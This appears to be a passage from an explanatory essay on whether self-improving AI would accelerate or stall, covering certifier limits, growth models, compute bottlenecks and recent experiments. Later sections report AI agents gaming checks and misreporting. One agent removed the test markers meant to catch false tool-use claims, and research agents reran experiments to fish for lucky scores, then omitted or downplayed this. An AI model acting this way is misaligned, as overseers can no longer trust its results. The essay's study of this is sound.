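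The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem, a classic result that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what programs do. They also prove that no searcher can always pick one improvement from a list if the list contains any, though this seems easier than judging every proposal and the searcher may read the program that generates the list. That program can start the list with a trick candidate that prints 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if it doesn't, then fill the rest with copies of p.

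Letting the certifier toss coins does not help, for much the same reason as in the 1956 theorem about machines with a fair coin. If a randomised certifier always finished and was wrong at most one time in three, a deterministic program could do its job perfectly. Keeping the certifier secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. A system that proposes changes might also learn to predict a secret certifier's decisions from its past ones.

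The theorems do not cover a certifier that consults a person, because Moser and colleagues do not count it as a program. But if human judgement is computable, the same limits apply in principle to a reviewer who always reaches a verdict, although it would be extremely hard to write a program that fools the reviewer.

A certifier can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A certifier that requires proofs, as the Gödel machine does, is more useful than either. With reliable axioms it accepts only real improvements, but Moser and colleagues prove that it must miss infinitely many others. Some of the programs it would need to replace score 0 because they run for ever, and no reliable system can prove this for every such program.

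### When the measured score misleads

The guarantees hold again if both the search and the programs it tests have limits. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it prints 1 within T steps, and the searcher considers at most B proposals, each of which must arrive within a fixed time. The searcher can then run every proposal and pick one that beats the current program, if there is one. With a thousand proposals and an hour for each test, this takes at most about six weeks on one machine, or an hour on a thousand machines. The trick candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole search inside itself, so it would run out of time and score 0.

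But the searcher is now reliable only about the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues give an example in which this measured score rises in every round while the true score, which has no time limit, falls. Here it is with ten tasks:

| Round | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
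| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In each round, the program gets faster at one task and loses the ability to do another. The certifier doesn't detect the loss because the program was too slow at that task to get any credit for it. This happens without any cheating or any program referring to itself.

Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the slow answers and show that they were disappearing. They do not know how fast the true score could fall if the system making the proposals adapted to the timing of these checks.

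The damage in this example has a limit, because an answer that is correct within the time allowed is also correct without a time limit. The true score therefore can't be lower than the measured one, and if the measured score reached ten, the true score would be ten too. Many real benchmarks lack this protection, because a program that has memorised the answers can get full marks without being able to do anything else.

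### Judging particular changes

The impossibility theorems are about certifiers that must be right about every possible program. The program that defeats a certifier contains a copy of it and does the opposite of what the copy predicts. A chess program's new search for moves out of check does neither, and a certifier can be wrong about the program that defeats it and still be right about every repair a chess program is likely to propose.

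Small errors add up over many rounds. If a certifier has a 1% chance of accepting a bad change in each round, its chance of accepting at least one bad change over a hundred rounds is about 63%. But a machine can prevent this by making its tests stricter as it goes.

Suppose a chess program accepts a new version only if it scores at least 55% in 922 games against the current one. If the new version is no stronger and the games are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits its chance of passing to e^(−2 × 922 × 0.05²), or about 1%. Every 139 extra games halves this limit. If the program adds 139 games to the test for each new proposal, the chance that it ever accepts a version no stronger than the one it replaces is at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2%, however many proposals it considers. The hundredth proposal would need 14,683 games, which is not many for a computer.

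This certifier would nearly always reject a version with a true expected score of 52%, so it would miss many small improvements. It also compares each version only with the previous one, and a program can beat its predecessor while getting worse against other opponents.

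## Would physical limits or diminishing returns stop the process?

Even if a machine recognised every real improvement, the improvements might get smaller or take longer to find. I. J. Good made the best-known argument that self-improvement would instead speed up. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than itself. He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

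Good's conclusion also depends on how much each machine improves on the one before. If a machine is 10% better at designing machines than the people who built it, it can design something they could not, but Good's definition does not determine whether its successor will be better by another 10%, by 5% or by a thousandth of a percent.

### Does each gain pay for the next?

Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that human-level AI will probably come, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it. He made explicit the assumption that the last stage depends on, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring "proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

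Small departures from this thesis make a very large difference. In the table, every machine gains 10% in its first round, and only the later rounds differ.

| Later gains | Ability after 100 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | About 14,000 times the start | None |
| Each 1% smaller than the last (10%, 9.9%, 9.8%, …) | About 460 times | About 17,000 times |
| Each a tenth smaller (10%, 9%, 8.1%, …) | 2.65 times | 2.65 times |
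| Each half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

After three rounds, the machine in the first row is 33% better than at the start and the one in the third row is 30% better. Nobody could tell them apart with noisy tests, even though the first will reach 14,000 and the third will never reach 3. The second row's ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter.

Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for a limited number of rounds. At 10% a round, a hundredfold increase takes 49. He regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thought a 10% gain in ability would, if anything, lead to a larger gain in the next generation. His example was that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing's ability led to a computer and the average person's would have led to nothing important. This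 shows that one step can be very large, but not that the next one will be, and later computers took the work of many thousands of engineers.

He also saw that the thesis, like the idea of a ceiling, depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, since a score that doubles every round rises by a fixed amount each round on a logarithmic scale. He suggested replacing intelligence with a specific ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. An explosion in that ability would matter to the rest of us only if other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, rose with it.

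### The growth equation

The same question has a continuous version. Let I be a machine's ability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c · I^r

where c is a positive constant and r measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, doubling the machine's ability doubles the rate at which it improves. Here is what happens to a machine that starts at I = 1 with c = 0.1 a year:

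| r | Formula for I after t years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 3 | 11 |
| 1/2 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 7.4 | About 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | Infinite at year 10 | – |

For any r above 1, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) show in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that if ability always grows at least as fast as the equation requires, it reaches infinity no later than I₀^(1−r)/(c(r − 1)), where I₀ is the starting ability. If r is at or below 1 and c is bounded, ability never reaches infinity. No real machine becomes infinitely able, so an r above 1 means that growth keeps accelerating until something the equation leaves out limits it.

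An argument that Chalmers credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff works roughly like the last row. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. Each doubling also doubles the designers' speed, so the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Within four years there would be infinitely many doublings, if physics allowed it.

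When r is below 1, returns diminish in the sense that the percentage gain per year keeps falling, but the machine still eventually passes every level of ability, even if r is negative. It has a ceiling only if its rate of improvement falls to zero at some finite level, as it does when the gains halve every round. "Diminishing returns" can therefore mean either that a machine never explodes or that it stops improving, and people who argue about self-improvement often move from the first meaning to the second without noticing.

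### Programs that ran out of steam

The historical evidence that self-improving programs stall was once quite strong. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many researchers called the idea of a program that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". For half a century, programs that learned from experience could learn only within an area fixed in advance, and more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat came closest with AM and Eurisko, which appeared to work well for a while and then stalled.

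Critics could also explain the failures. Every learner needs some bias about which patterns to expect, because any finite set of observations fits countless patterns. A strong bias makes learning fast but restricts what the program can learn, while a weak one makes learning hopelessly slow. The critics concluded that any workable learner must have a limited range. As further evidence, they could cite chimpanzees, which learn a good deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee.

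Hall replied that there may be a threshold for learning like the one Turing found for computing. A machine below it gets stuck, while one above it can keep improving itself without limit, given enough time. He took evolution as a hint of this, since a process that merely searches and builds should have stalled at single-celled life. His best example was the scientific community. An individual scientist can spend a career trapped by one set of assumptions, but other scientists start from different ones, and eventually somebody's assumptions fit. If engineers can build one machine as able as a research scientist, they can build a community of them. Hall concluded that unlimited learning is possible but would take off more slowly than people feared, because it would need the whole community.

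This is a good answer to the argument from bias, which shows only that a single fixed bias is limiting. But a few centuries of science are not much better evidence about whether there is a ceiling than a few decades of failed programs. Hall's claim about speed is weaker still. He described science and technology as improving themselves along an exponential trend, but the number of researchers was growing too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors which found that steady progress takes ever more research. In the growth equation, a scientific community of fixed size seems to have an r well below 1.

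### Does prediction become too hard to improve?

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Benthall tried to show that resistance to improvement would prevent an explosion. He began with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the rate of improvement equals effort divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall pointed out that resistance might rise too, because a system will probably find the easy improvements first. If effort and resistance both rise linearly with intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off and growth becomes linear.

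He then looked at prediction, which he took to be part of any kind of intelligence. On the standard Bayesian account, a predictor starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any evidence, and adjusts those probabilities as data come in. Benthall listed four things that such a predictor could improve:

- **Accuracy.** It can carry out the calculation more exactly, but it cannot do better than perfectly.
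- **Speed.** It can find faster methods, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **The prior.** It has no intelligent way to change this, because any good reason for a change would have to come from data.
- **Data.** This has no obvious limit, but the machine has to get it from the outside world.

He concluded that a machine can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself and would need better hardware and more data. This fits the earlier result that a closed predictor's first version limits which sequences it can learn.

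But showing that a limit exists doesn't show how far away it is. Perfect Bayesian calculation takes so much computation that no machine comes close to it except on small problems, so the first two items on Benthall's list leave a lot of room for improvement. AlphaZero's rise from random play to superhuman chess came almost entirely from better use of computation. Benthall gave no reason to think the limit lies close to human ability, and he said himself that his argument was not decisive. His strongest point is about data. However clever a machine is, it may have to wait ten years to learn how a drug affects people over ten years.

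Yampolskiy's convergence theory, presented in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, holds that all self-improving systems would end up with the same design. If intelligence has an upper limit, different systems would reach it by different routes, then shorten their own code to gain speed until each arrived at the smallest program with that level of ability.

The theory assumes a ceiling, so it gives no evidence that there is one. Yampolskiy allows that systems might not converge if intelligence is unbounded, if several programs tie for smallest, or if the systems specialise in different environments. A more basic problem is that short programs are often slow, like the perfect but impossibly slow chess program described earlier. Making a system faster would often require longer code, which could be written in a great many ways.

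### What physics allows

Physics limits computing, and we can estimate the limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100 chip, which AI companies have used widely since 2022, uses about 700 watts to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. One operation on ordinary hardware erases many bits, but even if it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient, but by a far smaller factor. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in principle use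 less energy, though nobody has built a useful one.

The other limits are much further away:

- **Speed.** Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states a second, where h is Planck's constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counted as energy, it could take about 5 × 10^50 steps a second, which is 5 × 10^35 times the H100's rate. Such a computer would be a ball of plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, so engineers will not get close.
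- **Memory.** Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region of a given size and energy can hold only so much information. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. An H100 has a memory of about 6 × 10^11.
- **Communication.** Light travels 10 centimetres during one tick of a three-gigahertz clock. It takes about 3,000 ticks to cross a data centre 300 metres wide, so the parts of a very large machine have to work fairly independently, rather like the members of Hall's scientific community.

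Exponential growth can use up a large margin quickly. A factor of 240,000 is only about 18 doublings, so if chips doubled in efficiency every two years, they would reach that version of Landauer's limit in about 36 years. Still, all of these limits are far above the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Chalmers remarks that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

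More ordinary obstacles would come first. The online essay *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that somebody has to make and install new chips before any program can run on them, and that even a very intelligent program would probably find it easier to buy chips than to take over a factory. Power stations and planning permission matter too. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These obstacles can slow a self-improving machine for years, but they don't set a permanent limit, because people keep building.

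### Limits in the problem itself

Some tasks, like checkers, have a best possible method. A clear recent example is matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time in modern AI. The textbook way to multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. Faster methods exist, and decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected somebody to reach 2 eventually.

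They were wrong. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier explains in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (November 2026) that OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and that outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November paper added the proof that no method can do better, and the exponent is formalised in Lean.

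For tables with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, the textbook method takes 10^12 steps, the previous record about 3 × 10^9 and the new method 10^9. An exponent of 2 would have reduced this to 10^8. So the machine found a threefold saving that people had missed, and proved that the remaining tenfold saving is impossible for any later machine, however intelligent.

This limit restricts progress less than it seems to, though. The exponent describes how the work grows for very large tables and leaves out constant factors. A method with a better exponent can be slower than a simpler one at every size people use, so engineers can keep making real programs faster. They can also design AI systems that need fewer multiplications.

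Yampolskiy draws a broader conclusion from problems that seem to have no efficient exact method. If the usual conjectures about them are true, he writes, better solutions will have to come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. This overstates the case, because the conjectures are about the hardest examples of these problems. One of the problems is finding the shortest tour of many cities. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest tour of 85,900 points, using clever methods because raw speed alone would not have been enough.

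A limit on one part of a system can hold back the whole. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, AI research requires compute for two processes, and AI helps with only one of them. If each uses half the compute, eliminating the compute needed for the process AI helps with only halves the total. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while that process improves, then slows when the other accounts for most of the compute.

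### Does AI research need more chips?

Estimates of r can draw partly on experience, because AI companies already use AI to do AI research. If programs replaced all the human researchers at a company while its stock of chips stayed the same, better algorithms would let it run more of these programs, which would find still better algorithms. Whether this would lead to an explosion depends partly on whether research needs experiments as much as it needs ideas.

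Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer that question using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how far each company changed its mix of the two when their relative price changed. If the elasticity is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of chips with more thinking, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully. Below 1, extra researchers soon end up just waiting for experimental results.

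Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. In the first, research depends on the total computing power available for it, and the elasticity is 2.58, so thinking can easily replace chips. In the second, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

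The difference comes from the growth of the models. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, as if they were substituting it for researchers. But the largest models grew faster than the price of computing power fell, so a single full-sized experiment became more expensive.

If the first version is right, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If the second is right, research effort has an upper limit however many programs are thinking, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves. Even in the second case, algorithms would keep improving, but not at an ever-increasing rate.

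The data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of experiments. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both results could be wrong, the second one badly.

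AI systems doing research could also get around the bottleneck by using smaller experiments, a possibility that wouldn't show up in data on past spending. Researchers often test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to larger ones. If AI systems learned to extrapolate from models a tenth of the size that people need, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments.

### Newer estimates

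Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each improvement in AI would have to help researchers for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

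Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that its models made them about four times as productive, and the models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply productivity by about four, while gains of 15% would have multiplied it by about nine. The fourfold figure is probably too high because staff were judging their own work, so the true gain per point is probably even further below the 15% threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising, so the latest value could be closer to 15%.

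Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reached a less clear result by separating two kinds of progress: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and how much work it does per unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but some tasks still need people, those people become the bottleneck. If AI can do more kinds of task but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

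For each kind, he calculated a return: how many times it doubles when total research effort doubles. An explosion needs both returns to be above 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks, but only 1.07 for efficiency. The second figure is the yearly growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, divided by that of research staff, 0.86 (both on a logarithmic scale). He lists similar estimates for other kinds of software:

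| Software | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, Tadepalli's efficiency estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Nearly every range includes 1, the value that separates an explosion from a slowdown. When Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. He finds that the actual rate of efficiency improvement is the most useful thing to measure, since it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

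His model deliberately leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it cannot settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised. If that bottleneck is real, an explosion is less likely than his calculation suggests. An extreme case from Cunningham and colleagues shows how the bottleneck could cap a model's ability. Suppose a model's ability is its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but improving the algorithms beyond what the compute can support adds nothing. With 10 units of compute, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100, but any further improvement has no effect without more compute.

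Companies buy more chips, partly with what they earn from better AI, so the ceiling in this example would keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies measure how much chips limit research at any given time by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then comparing the results. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI ones.

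## What happens when today's AI systems improve themselves?

Forecasts of accelerating progress assume that AI systems can do useful work on AI. Since 2024, researchers have trained models on their own output, let agents rewrite their own code, and given agents whole research projects. The results range from systems that steadily got worse to systems that nearly matched the best human engineers. Much of the difference comes from whether something outside the model checks its work.

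### Learning from one's own output

The simplest way to use a language model to train its successor is to have it generate a large amount of text for the successor to learn from. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this makes models worse, an effect called model collapse. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. Given an opening passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

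Rare subjects disappear first. Suppose one in a thousand sentences in the training text mentions falconry, and a model learns this rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none mentions falconry, in which case no later model in the line will learn about it. Chance can also make falconry more common, and on average its frequency does not change. But a subject that reaches zero can't come back, so variety tends to shrink over the generations.

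Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, puts the process into mathematical form. Let P be the distribution of real data, meaning the probability of every possible text, and let Qₜ be the distribution that the model produces in round t. A share αₜ of each round's training data comes from outside, and the model writes the rest. If the next model copies this mixture perfectly, then

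Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

According to the latest version of the paper, whether the model degenerates depends on the sum of the outside shares over all the rounds. This corrects an early version, which concluded that the model must degenerate if the outside share shrinks towards zero, as it might in a system that needed people less and less.

This follows from the equation, in which each round multiplies the remaining error, the difference between the model and the real data, by 1 − αₜ. If the outside shares αₜ are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. After n rounds the error is 1/(n + 1) of its original size, so the model still converges on the real data. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum never passes 0.65, and the error never falls below half its original size. With no outside data, the model does not change.

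Collapse also requires that each model learn from a finite sample of its predecessor's text and copy that sample too closely. Training errors then also accumulate, because no outside data correct them. Developers can largely prevent this by keeping their old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that in a simple statistical model, replacing the data every round makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Adding the new data to the old instead keeps the error to at most about 1.64 times its first-round value.

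Zenil's collapse result also applies only to models that imitate everything they are given. Suppose a model solves an equation in 20% of its attempts, and a checker discards the wrong answers. A successor that perfectly imitates the remaining answers will be right every time, even though its predecessor wrote all of them. Zenil does not count self-play or proof checking as closed loops, because the verdicts come from outside the model.

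A machine can be independent of people and still depend on the world for information. A robot in a laboratory, for example, could work for years without meeting a person and still learn from every measurement. The argument in the early version, that a truly autonomous machine would have to lose its outside signal, rests on confusing these two kinds of independence.

### Loops with an outside check

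In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, one language model both sets puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle involves a short Python program, an input and an output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the program shows whether the puzzle is valid and whether the answer is right, and the system needs no other outside check.

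The model earns a reward for each correct answer and for setting puzzles of the right difficulty. Setting a puzzle it always or never solves earns nothing. For any other puzzle, the reward for setting it is one minus the model's success rate, so the hardest solvable puzzles earn the most.

Zhao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-weight model that specialised in code, and gave it one trivial example program. Its average score on a set of coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, a larger gain than in coding, although every puzzle was about code. A version with 3 billion weights seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while larger ones were still improving. The "zero" in the method's name, Absolute Zero, refers only to the puzzles, because the original model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.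 Like the proof checker discussed earlier, the Python interpreter adds almost nothing to the system's Kolmogorov complexity, but its feedback was enough to produce these gains.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025), changes an agent's code but not the weights of its language model. It uses tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants, and the parent edits its own code in response to its past failures. A new agent enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This helps the search escape dead ends, because the descendants of a low-scoring agent may score well.

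Over 80 rounds, the agents' best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on exercises in several programming languages, their best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose among them.

Eighty rounds are too few to show where the process would level off. But the language model and the rule for choosing parents never changed, so there was presumably a limit to what better tools could achieve. The system also had the usual problem with certifiers. In an experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect those claims.

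### An automated training team

Developers first train a language model on general text and then post-train it, which means training it further in particular skills. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon handed all of post-training to AI agents. The agents had to change the weights of a model with 30 billion of them to make it better at logic puzzles for a public competition run by the chip company Nvidia.

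Each round had four steps:

1. Eight identical agents started from the same training set-up, which people had written and checked. One repeated the standard recipe to measure the noise, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of data.
2. The agents ran their own training jobs, fixed what broke, and recorded their results.
3. Another agent collected the evidence and looked up the competition scores.
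4. A managing agent rewrote the search plan for the next round, under a set of rules it could not edit.

The eight agents carried no memory from one round to the next. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialist agents that passed half-finished work to one another, as people do, but unintended changes accumulated along with the intended ones, and nobody could tell which had helped.

| Round | Score on the internal test | Competition score |
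|---|---|---|
| 0 (the starting recipe) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the automated entry ranked eighth of about 4,000 when Shi and colleagues wrote their report. Its gains had fallen from two points a round to one, but four rounds are too few to tell whether they would eventually stop.

In round 3, the agents found that they could raise the internal score by training on equation puzzles, where accuracy rose from about 65% to as much as 82%, but the competition score barely moved. When they cut back on equations, accuracy on those puzzles fell without hurting the competition score. The managing agent then revised the plan for round 4, asking for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the competition score.

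Shi and colleagues see this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That is a little generous, since the human-written rules already gave priority to the competition score and required the managing agent to watch the gap between that score and the internal test. The episode does show how much the system needed the outside score, because round 3 would have looked like a great success on the internal test alone.

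The final score may also be slightly inflated, because the agents used the competition's public scores to guide their search. Nobody has yet repeated the run. It was also not recursive, because every round began from the same starting point and the improved model never took over the research.

Other automated systems have done about as well. *EvoTrainer* (2026) automated reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. It beat a human-designed recipe by 2.9 points in mathematics and by 4.4 points on software problems with the larger of two models, and roughly matched it in two other comparisons. A simpler automated loop that used only the scores left the model worse at coding than it was without reinforcement learning.

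AI companies have started using their AI systems to improve their own products. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, a technical and safety report, does not mention the post-training.

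### New abilities, or old ones used more reliably?

Reinforcement learning is the method behind Absolute Zero and much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether it teaches models anything new. They compared models before and after this training, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both were given many attempts, sometimes hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding answers the original models could already produce, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

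An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two. The average share of problems it solves rises from 5% to 72% with one attempt at each, but falls from over 99% to 80% with a hundred.

Three replies appeared within months. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In one commonly used contest, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught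 a model a set of made-up text operations and then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model learned to handle longer chains than any in its training.

So the training can add abilities, at least under good conditions. The two sides also disagree about what counts as already having an ability. A language model gives every text a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it could solve any problem that has a written solution. Suppose a proof takes fifty steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10^15 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will complete the proof 61% of the time. The original model could get any single step right, but it would be odd to say that it could already do the proof. AlphaZero's training likewise made good moves more likely, starting from nearly random play.

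Yue and colleagues did identify a real obstacle, which is that a model learns from rewards only if some of its attempts succeed. It learns nothing from a problem it never solves. It needs easier problems first, or credit for partial success, like the clicks that help the thief open Ashby's worn padlock. The half of Absolute Zero that sets puzzles is meant to supply those easier problems.

### Can AI agents invent a training method?

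A-Evolve-Training's agents mostly combined known techniques. To keep improving beyond the best techniques people know, agents would have to invent better ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether they can, run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each, with no internet access, and asked them for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen that paper.

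GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Its improvement also seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models claimed more than this. They reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Even when a method is useless, the best of ten runs will on average score about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Researchers who use such agents therefore have to check their results, which takes up some of the time the agents save.

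Newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, but they still could not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it, got several bad results and gave up. The models evidently had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as having them. The test was hard, though, because the human method was a published success and Epoch did not count failed human ideas. The test also used only one method as its standard.

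Kirgis and colleagues chose a less restricted task. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its language model, further money for GPUs, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. The overall scores were 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

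The two agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions similar to those the human researchers had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

The agents had a good evaluator, so their failure can't be blamed on the lack of one. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an approach and could not use feedback.

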